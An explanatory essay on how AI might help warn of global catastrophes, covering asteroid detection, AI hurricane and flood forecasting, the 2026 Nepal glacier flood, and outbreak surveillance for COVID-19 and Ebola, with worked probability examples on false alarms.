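# How AI could help prevent global catastrophes, and how its own risks could be brought down to the level of other technologies

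## What counts as a global catastrophe and how a warning can prevent one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as recognising speech, solving problems and making predictions. Weather services, health agencies and security teams use AI to forecast storms, scan for disease outbreaks and find flaws in software. Some researchers hope it could also help prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other global disasters. But AI also carries catastrophic risks, and no developer of the most capable systems has shown that these are as low as the risks people accept from airliners or nuclear power plants. Comparing AI's possible benefits with its risks requires some terms from the study of disasters and some basic probability.

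### Where to draw the line

A global catastrophe is an event that kills many millions of people or does comparable damage across several continents. Cernev, in a paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, sets the threshold at more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. The forecasting platform Metaculus sets it at a tenth of humanity, which today is over 800 million people, about eighty times Cernev's figure for deaths. According to the essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, Metaculus asked its forecasters to estimate the chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within any five-year period before 2100.

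The choice of threshold determines how many past catastrophes there are to study. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 and several wars and famines pass the lower threshold. The world's population never shrank by a tenth in five years during the twentieth century, so the higher threshold leaves almost no modern cases to learn from.

Death tolls are also an incomplete measure of global catastrophe. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and heart disease more than 20 million, yet people don't call either a global catastrophe. They infer that the definition with the lower death toll is meant for sudden, new events, and they object that this would exclude slow harms such as climate change. US law describes global catastrophes without numbers, as events that "significantly harm or set back human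 civilization at the global scale", and reserves the term "existential risk" for outcomes that end in human extinction.

Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote their assessment for the US government after Congress asked for one in 2022. It covers six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
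| Asteroid or comet impact | 30 m object: about every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3,000 m, with global devastation: every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Severe climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Good on near-term temperatures, weak on tipping points |
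| Severe pandemic | Rising for natural pandemics | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcano | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, unclear when, where and with what global effect |

Willis and colleagues expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall over the next decade, and the other four risks to grow because of human activity. For AI, they consider the uncertainty too large to say by how much. The two hazards with usable frequency estimates are both natural. For nuclear war and AI, which depend on what people do, estimates either vary very widely or are missing.

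### Preventing, containing, surviving

Preventing a catastrophe means stopping it before it begins, as when a spacecraft pushes an asteroid off its course or two governments defuse a crisis before anyone launches a missile. Containing one means stopping an event that has already begun before it reaches global scale, as when health workers isolate the first cases of an outbreak. Surviving one means keeping people alive through damage that nobody stopped, with food stocks, shelters and a working government.

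The value of a warning depends on which of these is still possible. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to stop a supervolcano from erupting, so even a perfect forecast would only let people evacuate and stock up on supplies. An early enough warning of an asteroid, however, can let people prevent the disaster entirely.

### The warning chain in planetary defence

The steps in the warning chain are sensing a danger, detection, interpretation, decision and protective action. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm, and people must both decide and act within it. Planetary defence, the effort to protect Earth from asteroids and comets, provides a recent, well-documented example of most of these steps.

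An asteroid warning starts with sky surveys. Telescopes photograph the sky repeatedly, and astronomers look for points of light that move. On 27 December 2024, the Chilean station of ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey, reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4. Automated software, including a European Space Agency (ESA) system named Aegis, soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth in 2032, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

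Three centres that calculate orbits interpreted the data, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one at ESA and a third named NEODyS. They supply results to the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers that grew out of a United Nations recommendation. Under an existing rule, IAWN issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. On 29 January 2025 the chance was 1.3%, and the network sent out *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The notice gave a size of 40 to 90 metres, possible blast damage up to 50 km from the impact site, and a corridor of places at risk from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia. An impact would have been a regional disaster, far short of a global catastrophe.

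The notice went to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informs member states, and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which ESA chairs. Both groups had already decided what would happen next. If the probability stayed above 1%, the planning group would make recommendations to the UN and might begin to compare spacecraft options (ESA, 2025). After its steering committee met on 4 February, the network listed what would trigger its next messages (IAWN, 2025). It would send one if the probability rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, and an all-clear if it fell below 1%. It would also report if the probability was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

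On 18 February the impact probability reached 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). A day later it fell to 1.5%. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the all-clear issued on 24 February, put it at 0.004%.

Impact probabilities usually climb before they collapse, for a simple geometric reason. Early observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the date of the possible impact, and the impact probability is roughly the share of that strip that Earth covers. New observations shorten the strip, and halving it doubles the probability as long as Earth still lies on it. Once the strip no longer reaches Earth, the probability drops to almost zero. A 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained for another year, until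 NASA (2026) ruled it out with new images from the James Webb Space Telescope.

Nobody had to take protective action against 2024 YR4, but space agencies have tested a way to deflect an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 NASA steered its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Each orbit had taken about 11 hours and 55 minutes. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (2023) used two independent methods to show that the impact made the orbit 33 minutes shorter, give or take one minute. Such a large change suggests that debris flying off the surface gave the asteroid a considerable extra push.

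Even so, the collision slowed Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, and such a nudge is enough only with sufficient advance warning, according to Lea (2026) in *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system*. By rough arithmetic that leaves out orbital mechanics, a nudge of that size would move an asteroid about 85 km from its old path in a year. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so an asteroid as heavy as Dimorphos would need the push decades before impact. Smaller asteroids are easier to move. IAWN's *2024 YR4* lists that asteroid's diameter as about 60 metres, which gives it roughly a sixteenth of the volume of Dimorphos, and the first alert came almost eight years before the possible impact.

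Asteroid deflection is still in development. ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Didymos and Dimorphos in late 2026 and found that Dimorphos was tumbling, with one face flattened into a crater as wide as the asteroid and hundreds of boulders in orbit, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Michael Kueppers, Hera's mission scientist, says in The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026) that engineers need this kind of detail before they can use the method on another asteroid.

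This success depended very little on AI. It relied on telescopes, the laws of motion and a procedure that space agencies had on paper by 2017. Aegis is automated, but ESA does not describe it as AI. Machine learning may help survey teams sift their images, though neither ESA nor IAWN credits it with a part in this success. The lessons in IAWN's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025) concern people and data: keeping direct contact with key observers, having several centres calculate separately, using several observatories so that one station's bias cannot mislead everyone, and guarding against bad analyses.

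### Why alarms about rare events are hard to trust

Asteroid warnings are easy to check because astronomers can observe the object again and the physics leaves little room for interpretation. Warnings about most other hazards rest on weaker evidence, so the rarer the event, the more likely a warning is to be false.

Two numbers describe an alarm system. The detection rate is the share of real dangers that set it off. The false alarm rate is the share of checks *without* a real danger in which it goes off anyway. Neither number answers the question a decision-maker has, which is how likely the danger is once the alarm has sounded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does:

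P(danger given alarm) = P(alarm given danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(alarm)

P(alarm) counts every way the alarm can sound, so it is the sum of the true alarms and the false ones.

Suppose a system checks once a week for an event that happens once a century, with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. A century has about 5,200 weekly checks, and one of them falls in the week of the event. Over the century, the system will raise an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 52 false ones (1% of the other 5,199 checks). The chance that any given alarm is right is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 52), or about 2%.

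| False alarm rate | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 15% |
| 0.02% | 1 | 48% |
| 0.002% | 0.1 | 90% |

For an alarm to have an even chance of being right, the system's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%. Catching more real events would hardly help. If the system caught every one but kept its 1% false alarm rate, an alarm would still be right only about 2% of the time.

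A second check can do much more if it is independent of the first. If another system with the same two rates must confirm each alarm, 0.9 true alarms and about 0.5 false ones remain per century, so a confirmed alarm is right 63% of the time. Confirmation adds nothing if both systems use the same faulty data, which is why there is a case for separate orbit centres and several observatories.

Rarity also makes the false alarm and detection rates hard to establish. If a system runs for *n* checks without a false alarm, we can be 95% confident only that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Establishing a rate below 0.02% this way takes 15,000 checks, or nearly 290 years of weekly ones. Developers can shorten the wait by testing on old records or in many places at once. The detection rate is even harder to establish, because a once-a-century event provides hardly any real cases to test on,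 so developers have to use simulations instead.

Like the alarm in the example, the first notice about asteroid 2024 YR4 concerned a threat that was unlikely to be real, with a 1.3% chance of impact. It was still useful because IAWN published the probability and attached only small steps to it. At 1%, governments receive a letter and astronomers keep observing, while planning on the ground starts only at 10%. This approach will be used more often, since ESA expects new survey telescopes to find more objects of this kind. It works when there are years to spare, but it helps much less when someone must decide within minutes or when the response would do great harm if the alarm were false.

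### Risk, dual use and two kinds of AI

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An event that would kill 10 million people and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year has the same average, but a society can learn from it and adjust its defences, while it may get no such practice with the rare event.

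A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. Regulators of airliners and nuclear plants use numerical limits of this kind, and researchers have proposed one for AI. IAWN's 1% rule determines when the network sends a warning, not how much impact risk is acceptable.

A capability is dual-use if it can serve both protection and attack. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it, though it would be a very slow weapon. Knowledge of how a virus spreads is a more practical worry, because it can help both a vaccine designer and someone who wants to start an epidemic.

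How much dual use matters for AI depends on the kind of system. A narrow model is trained for one task, such as forecasting weather, and when it fails it produces a bad forecast, which meteorologists can count. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs, so many of their abilities are dual use and their failures are much harder to list in advance. Willis and colleagues worry that AI will amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and that it could destabilise governments and critical infrastructure or leave humans without control. People can avoid most of those dangers if a narrow model can supply the warning, but if only frontier AI can, they have to weigh the dangers against the protection it offers.

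## Weather, flood and earthquake warnings

Weather forecasting has the longest record of any use of AI for warning, and it is the easiest to check because researchers can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days. Most of the systems are narrow models, so dual use is a minor concern. It is still unclear how good they are, and whether skill at forecasting storms would help in a disaster large enough to count as a global catastrophe.

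### How a learned weather model works

A conventional forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses the laws of physics to calculate what comes next, which takes a supercomputer hours. A learned model replaces most of that calculation with a neural network, a very large formula with numbers that engineers adjust to fit past weather.

The training material is a reanalysis. To make one, weather centres collect decades of old measurements from ground stations, balloons, ships and satellites, and use a physics-based model to fill the gaps between them. The result is a complete map of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity for every few hours of the past. Engineers feed the network the map for one moment, and it produces a map for a later one, typically six hours on. They measure how far the result is from the real map, adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and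 repeat this across the whole archive until the network approximates a rule of the form

state in six hours = f(state now)

For a longer forecast, the software feeds each output back in as the next input. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, and each step carries forward the errors of the one before. The atmosphere also magnifies any inaccuracy in the first map, and training cannot fix this.

Forecasters estimate probabilities by running the model many times, with slightly different starting maps or with random variation inside the network. If a hurricane passes over a city in 200 of 1,000 runs, the forecast gives that city a 20% chance of being hit. A faster model makes more runs practical. Reto Knutti, a climate physicist at ETH Zurich, says in eNCA's *Researchers eye AI revolution in natural disaster forecasts* (2026) that a learned model can forecast several days of weather for the whole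 globe in about a minute. Google executives Matias and Brandt (2026) say in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that the company's cyclone model generates up to 1,000 scenarios up to 15 days ahead.

Extra runs help most with unlikely outcomes. An outcome with a 1% chance will be missing from 50 runs about 60% of the time, while in 1,000 runs it should turn up about ten times. But all the runs use the same network, so if it handles some kind of storm badly, a thousand runs will repeat the mistake, and their agreement will make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

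James Franklin, a former chief forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), told Michigan Public (2025) that models like Google's use patterns in historical records, some too subtle for a person to find, and contain no physics. Google used past global weather and 45 years of records of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, for its hurricane model, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

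### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

Every six hours the NHC forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season it compares those forecasts with the storm's reconstructed path. It first used AI models in real time in the 2025 season. For that season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, tested the official forecast and the main models on the same cases, so no model could score better by skipping hard cases. The table gives average position errors for the Atlantic, converted to kilometres. The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses no information about the current atmosphere.

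| Time ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | European physics model | US physics model | Baseline | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 58 | 49 | 70 | 85 | 164 | 170 |
| 2 days | 91 | 77 | 121 | 146 | 354 | 135 |
| 3 days | 151 | 123 | 190 | 238 | 544 | 103 |
| 4 days | 211 | 207 | 234 | 410 | 699 | 78 |
| 5 days | 312 | 321 | 323 | 671 | 794 | 59 |

Forecasters define skill as the percentage improvement over the baseline:

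skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

At three days this comes to about 77% for DeepMind's model and 72% for the official forecast. At five days the official forecast was 3% closer, but that means little because there were only 59 cases, many of them forecasts for the same storm made a few hours apart. The comparison also leaves out the first two storms of the season, when DeepMind's model was not yet available. In the eastern Pacific the model beat the official forecast from two days onwards, and its five-day error was 22% smaller, though that is based on only 49 cases.

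Google claims that its model gives forecasters an extra day, because its three-day forecasts are as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models (Matias and Brandt). The figures above support this when the comparison is with physics models. DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was 123 km, and the European model's two-day error was 121 km. But public warnings are based on the official forecast, which combines many models with human judgement. By interpolation, the official forecast's error reached 123 km at about 63 hours, so DeepMind's gain over what the public already had was about nine hours.

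In a question-and-answer piece from the National Weather Service (2026), the center's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, explains that it began to bring AI models into its guidance during the season. DeepMind's output may therefore have improved the official forecast it was compared with. The verification may also not be fully independent, because Google developed the model with scientists from the NHC and from an institute at Colorado State University, and one of the four people who wrote the verification works at that institute. This would worry me more if the test involved opinions rather than measuring distances on a map.

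Wind speed is harder to forecast than position. DeepMind's model predicted it about as accurately as the official forecast and better than any other individual model. The difficult cases are storms that intensify rapidly, with winds rising by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues found that human forecasters had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time for such storms in the Atlantic from the 2023 to 2025 seasons, though most of those storms came before DeepMind's model existed.

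Other AI models have a more mixed record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI model alongside its physics-based one. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that in 2025 the AI model predicted storm tracks better than the physics-based model but showed no skill at predicting wind speed. The physics-based model had little or no skill on wind speed either, so the weakness is not unique to AI. Global models tend to use grids too coarse to capture a hurricane's core, and Google's use of cyclone records may have helped its model get around this problem.

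Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Models gave widely different paths for the storm, but four days before landfall the US National Hurricane Center predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica and was off by only 20 km, according to a review by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. DeepMind's model did about as well as the official forecast or slightly better.

DeepMind's model has kept its lead into a second season. Up to 6 September 2026, it had the smallest track errors of any public model in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, according to Franklin's figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Those figures cover only part of the season.

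### Rivers without gauges and phones as seismometers

Google's stated aim is that "no one should be surprised by a natural disaster", which covers floods as well as hurricanes. Forecasters usually tune a flood model to past measurements from the same river, but many rivers have no gauge. A machine-learning model can learn how rainfall and terrain relate to river flow from rivers with gauges, then forecast floods on rivers without them. Matias and Brandt say that Google uses this method to forecast river floods up to seven days ahead for more than two billion people in around 150 countries. The company also claims to give up to 24 hours' notice of flash floods in cities. For that work, it used its general-purpose AI, Gemini, to turn millions of public reports into a dataset. General-purpose AI can therefore help build a warning system even if it doesn't issue the warnings.

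The number of people covered doesn't measure how often the forecasts are right. Google's river model was peer reviewed at *Nature*, but the reviewers checked the research, not the daily service. The model is useful on rivers without gauges because nobody is measuring the water there, but this also makes its accuracy hard to establish. Researchers can get around this by withholding some gauged rivers from the training data and testing the model on those. They can also compare Google's forecasts with those of the Global Flood Awareness System, a European public service that issues daily forecasts up to 30 days ahead, according to *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (Shaik, Demil and Oussalah, 2025).

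Earthquake alerts give much less warning, because they detect an earthquake that has already started. An earthquake sends out fast primary waves, which do little damage, and slower secondary waves, which shake the ground harder. Google's software combines readings from the motion sensors in many Android phones to recognise the first waves, estimate the earthquake's location and strength, and alert people further away.

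An earthquake's secondary waves travel at about 3.5 km per second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 km away. If the system takes 10 seconds to send its alert, people there have about 19 seconds of warning, enough to get under a table. People within 35 km, where the shaking is usually worst, get no warning.

### The Nepal flood of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 a mass of ice and rock broke off a mountain in the Langtang range, near Nepal's border with China. Two days later, Liu, Khatri and colleagues (2026) concluded in a rapid assessment, *RHA Report No. NP3*, that the debris had dammed a river in the valley below, probably for only a few minutes, and that the dam's failure had released a flood.

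| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:37 | The mountainside collapses, and seismometers around the world record it |
| 08:44 | The flood destroys the border post |
| 08:56 to 09:00 | Nepal's flood forecasters hear of it by telephone |
| About 09:15 | The authorities send text alerts |
| About 13:00 | The flood reaches Mugling, more than 130 km downstream |
| 15:30 | The flood reaches the edge of the plains |

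Accounts differ on the timing of the alerts. Rauniyar (2026), in *The Langtang Collapse*, puts them shortly before 09:00, while The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal needs to overhaul its early warning system* (2026) gives 09:15 and adds that some messages arrived as late as 09:42. Searchers recovered 1,464 bodies, and by early December Nepal had declared 3,915 missing people dead, according to Fraza's *У Непалі майже чотири тисячі зниклих безвісти офіційно визнали загиблими* (2026), which cites Reuters. Some people may be counted in both figures, since the authorities had identified only 112 of the bodies.

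The chain was weak from its first step. Axios' *Why Nepal's rare, deadly flood struck without warning* (2026) explains that Nepal's system monitored rainfall and the larger rivers, but this flood began under a clear sky. A 2020 inventory listed 47 dangerous glacial lakes in the region's river basins, but this flood did not come from a lake. Satellite images might have helped. Rauniyar writes that the available satellite record showed no substantial deformation of the slope, whereas eNCA cites a report in *Nature* that images contained some warning signs. Both accounts could be true if the signs were strong enough to justify monitoring the slope more closely but too weak to predict a collapse.

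The collapse registered as a tremor of about magnitude 5.2, but officials at first mistook it for an earthquake. Down To Earth's *Himalayan hazards are becoming more complex* argues that they could not simply have acted on that signal. Rauniyar is more critical, pointing to a similar disaster at Chamoli in India in 2021. Researchers showed afterward that seismic networks can distinguish a huge landslide from ordinary ground noise, and could in principle trigger alerts within minutes.

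Both have a point. Tremors of this size are far more common than mountain collapses, so alerts after every one would nearly always be false alarms. A narrow model that classifies seismic signals could reduce the false alarms. A second signal was also available, because the river station at Syabrubesi stopped transmitting soon after the flood began, according to The New Indian Express' *Nepal flood warning came 38 minutes after glacier collapse*. A suspicious tremor followed within minutes by a gauge failure is much stronger evidence than either alone, although a real earthquake could also disable a gauge. Nobody had connected the two signals, and people passed on the news by telephone.

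Rauniyar proposes an automatic system that alerts the public within five minutes of the seismic signal. The flood reached the border after seven minutes, so people there would have had two minutes' warning. Further down the valley, even a short warning helped. One family escaped after a text message that came 10 to 15 minutes before the water, ThePrint reported, and a headteacher with minutes' notice got 900 children out of her school. The flood reached Mugling more than four hours after the collapse.

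Rauniyar goes further and says that most victims died far downstream, where there was time to warn them. He bases this on the death toll being highest in the downstream districts, but rivers carry bodies a long way, so this does not establish where people died. It remains uncertain how many lives a faster alert could have saved.

The warning chain worked in two other cases, where there was more time. In early 2025, scientists and residents noticed growing rockfalls above the Swiss village of Blatten. National Geographic's *Nepal’s Glaciers Will Flood Again. Can Scientists Predict the Next One?* reports that the authorities evacuated the village about a week before a glacier collapse destroyed it, and that no resident died. On 27 August 2026, the day after the Nepal flood, China warned Nepal about a new lake behind the debris and gave estimates of its volume and when it might burst. The lake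 drained without a second disaster.

AI could make cases like Blatten more common by searching satellite archives for unstable slopes. Many of its alarms would be false, but the first response to one would be to install instruments, which is cheap. These searches would not fix the other gaps in warning systems. In The Straits Times' *Nepal floods expose gaps in warning systems, China data-sharing*, Nepal's disaster chief, Dharam Raj Uprety, says the country has no weather stations in its high mountains, and Nepal and China have yet to sign a formal agreement to share data.

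### Volcanic winters and failed harvests

The Nepal flood killed thousands of people, far fewer than a global catastrophe would. Weather is most likely to cause one by damaging the food supply. A very large volcanic eruption, for example, can cause a volcanic winter, in which a haze of sulphur particles spreads through the upper atmosphere, dims the sunlight for a year or more and ruins harvests on several continents.

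A model that learns from the recent past is poorly suited to forecasting the weather after a supereruption. If supereruptions happen about every 15,000 years, a 45-year record has roughly a 0.3% chance of containing one. The largest eruption of the past 45 years, Pinatubo in 1991, cooled the planet by only about half a degree Celsius. Scientists can reduce the sunlight in a physics model and calculate the consequences, but a learned model usually has no such setting, and it learned its rules from data recorded under normal sunlight. It might still forecast the next few days tolerably, since the starting maps would already include the colder air, but there is little reason to trust its forecast for the next growing season.

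Success with hurricanes does not show that an AI model can forecast unfamiliar events. The 2025 Atlantic season had three storms of Category 5, the highest class. That is rare, but the training records contain other Category 5 storms. Engineers can test a model on unfamiliar events by removing a whole class of storms from the training data and then checking its forecasts for them. Passing this test would show only that the model can forecast stronger versions of familiar storms under normal sunlight.

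One way to make up for the missing historical data is to train on simulations. Scientists could simulate many hypothetical eruptions with a physics model and train a faster machine learning model on the results. The faster model would let them explore thousands of cases soon after a real eruption, though its forecasts could not be more reliable than the simulations it was trained on.

The risk of simultaneous harvest failures is hard to estimate even when no volcano is involved. If three major grain regions each have a disastrous harvest one year in ten, and the failures are independent, all three regions fail together once in 1,000 years. If a shared cause, such as a shift in global wind patterns, also ruins all three harvests once a century, the triple failure happens about once every 90 years. A few decades of data can give a decent estimate of the one-in-ten figure but very little information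 about the shared cause, which accounts for nearly all of the risk.

Research on this is at an early stage. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) includes interconnected shocks among eight areas where AI might help scientists, but it covers research methods rather than direct applications. Google DeepMind partly funded the work and employs two of the contributors. Existing services are more modest. Shaik and colleagues describe one, the Famine Early Warning System Network, which analyses how weather affects crops and gives decision-makers monthly updates.

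A great volcanic eruption would be obvious without AI, but the worst food shortages would come months later. Governments would need to know which crops were likely to fail, where hardier ones could still grow and how long grain stocks would last. Better regional forecasts could help with all of this, but only if farmers could get different seed in time and countries with spare grain kept selling it.

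## Detecting disease outbreaks early

People may be able to contain an outbreak if they learn of it while few are infected. Two kinds of system search for outbreaks before doctors and laboratories report them. One scans news and social media for accounts of unusual illness, and the other sequences genetic material from sewage or travellers. AI does much of the news scanning but so far only a small part of the sequencing work.

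### What two weeks are worth

While an epidemic grows unchecked, infections double at regular intervals:

infections after t days = infections today × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

If infections double every three days, they multiply by about 25 in two weeks (14 ÷ 3, or about 4.7, doublings). A government that acts two weeks earlier might have to trace the contacts of 400 people instead of 10,000. The table shows how many times fewer infections there are when a government acts earlier.

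| Time gained | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 1 week | 5 | 1.4 |
| 2 weeks | 25 | 2 |
| 3 weeks | 128 | 2.8 |

The advantage of early detection lasts if control measures stop the epidemic from growing. If they only slow its growth, the epidemic can still become very large, though hospitals have more time to prepare.

### Scanning the news

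HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, and BlueDot, a company in Toronto, were scanning the news before COVID-19. EPIWATCH comes from the University of New South Wales in Sydney. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system, which more than 125 countries use, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks*.

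Outbreak-detection systems follow roughly the same steps. Software collects articles, official bulletins and social media posts in many languages. A language-processing program picks out the ones about illness and extracts the symptoms, the place and the number of patients. It groups reports of the same event and ranks them by seriousness. Analysts then read the most worrying items, look for a second source and ask people near the scene. At BEACON, a newer system at Boston University, analysts in 13 countries check the software's findings before publication, according to Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026).

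Some programs make errors as simple as confusing one agency's count of new cases with another's running total, which can make a steady outbreak look as if it is growing rapidly. Google made a different mistake with Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's searches. Experts criticised it for overestimating the disease, and Google closed the site in 2015, according to PBS's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans*.

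Human checking can clear up a rumour quickly. In October 2020, media in South Sudan reported three sudden deaths with bleeding, which raised fears of Ebola. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* describes how a network of volunteers investigated the reports. The volunteers confirmed the deaths, but the bodies had been buried before a team could take samples. Three more patients with similar symptoms tested negative for Ebola and related viruses, and the fears subsided.

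Accurate reports also pose a problem for anyone looking for the next pandemic, because nearly all outbreaks stay local. BEACON reported more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year, about three a day, and nearly all of these would be false alarms if treated as warnings of a global catastrophe. Few studies have thoroughly assessed such systems, according to *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System*, so it is unclear how often their reports are inaccurate.

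### The last days of December 2019

BlueDot and HealthMap both became known for warning about COVID-19 early. The sequence of events gives most of the credit to doctors in Wuhan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December | First confirmed case, according to Wuhan's health authority |
| 26 December | Zhang Jixian, a hospital doctor, notices abnormal lung scans in a couple and their son |
| 27 December | Her hospital reports four abnormal scans to the local disease control centre |
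| 29 December | City and provincial health departments receive a report about patients who all work at one seafood market |
| 30 December | Li Wenliang, another doctor, warns former classmates online, and the authorities summon him hours later |
| 30 December, about 7 p.m. in New York | Marjorie Pollack of ProMED, a volunteer-led alert service, starts to prepare a warning |
| 30 December, 11:12 p.m. in Boston | HealthMap's software sends an alert and rates its seriousness 3 out of 5 |
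| About half an hour later | ProMED publishes a more detailed report |
| 31 December | China notifies WHO and sends national experts to Wuhan; BlueDot follows HealthMap |

HealthMap's software sent its alert about the Wuhan outbreak half an hour before ProMED's volunteers sent theirs. If infections double every three days, responding half an hour earlier means about 0.5% fewer infections. ProMED's Pollack had started investigating four hours before the software's alert, after a contact sent her a post about a notice from Wuhan's health agency. HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise their alert's importance (PBS). *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared three systems and ranked ProMED first, one day ahead of the official notification. Part of that one-day lead comes from the time difference, since it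 was already midday on 31 December in Wuhan when HealthMap sent its alert.

Better software would probably not have found the COVID-19 outbreak much sooner, because there were so few early reports to analyze. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* describes a search for earlier signs that found only two potentially relevant news reports from before 31 December 2019, one of which was apparently withdrawn later. There were 11 reports of pneumonia in the last three months of 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018.

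*Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* counts 20 days from the first case to the hospital's report, compared with six days for the first case of H7N9 bird flu in Shanghai in 2013. In the two extra weeks, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about 25-fold. The comparison is a little unfair to Wuhan, because a single pneumonia patient in winter gives a doctor no reason for alarm. Zhang became alarmed after seeing a whole family with the same abnormality.

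Governments were then slow to act on the warning. In early January, BlueDot's founder and a Toronto doctor used flight data to predict where the virus would spread, and cases soon appeared in places they had named, including Thailand and Japan. China shared the virus's genetic sequence on 12 January. Wuhan stopped outbound commercial flights in late January, after an estimated five million people had left the city. WHO's European region began COVID-19 surveillance on 27 January, according to *First cases of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the WHO European Region*. That was 27 days after China's notification, enough time for nine doublings, a 512-fold increase.

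### Ebola in 2026

The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested newer systems under harder conditions. The Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine, caused the outbreak. It spread in Ituri, a province with armed conflict, where malaria and typhoid cause similar fevers.

*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) lists four suspicious clusters that BEACON reported in March and April. Three had negative first tests, the fourth had no published result, and nobody has publicly explained any of them. Bhadelia and colleagues, who work on BEACON, do not claim that the clusters belonged to the outbreak. Without a diagnosis, the clusters cannot be counted as successes or false alarms. The outbreak came to light in Ituri, but two of the clusters were elsewhere in Congo, one was in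 Burundi and one was in South Sudan, so teams sent to all four would still have missed the place where it was found.

Open sources did eventually provide a warning. On 5 May WHO's office in Congo noticed social media reports of deaths in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area of Ituri. A laboratory in the provincial capital tested 20 samples for Ebola and found nothing, because its standard test cannot detect the Bundibugyo species. By the time the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, according to WHO (2026). Congolese officials told Reuters that staff had also stored and shipped the samples badly (Dawn, *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected in Congo*). The outbreak was five times as large when it was confirmed as West Africa's was when it became public in 2014, according to Think Global Health's *Charting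 Ebola Responses* (2026).

WHO describes a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and confirmation, though its own dates are about three weeks apart. The true gap was longer, since genetic analysis suggests the virus had been spreading for at least a month and a half by late May, and so since mid-April at the latest (Bhadelia and colleagues). By 17 June Congo had 896 confirmed cases and 234 confirmed deaths.

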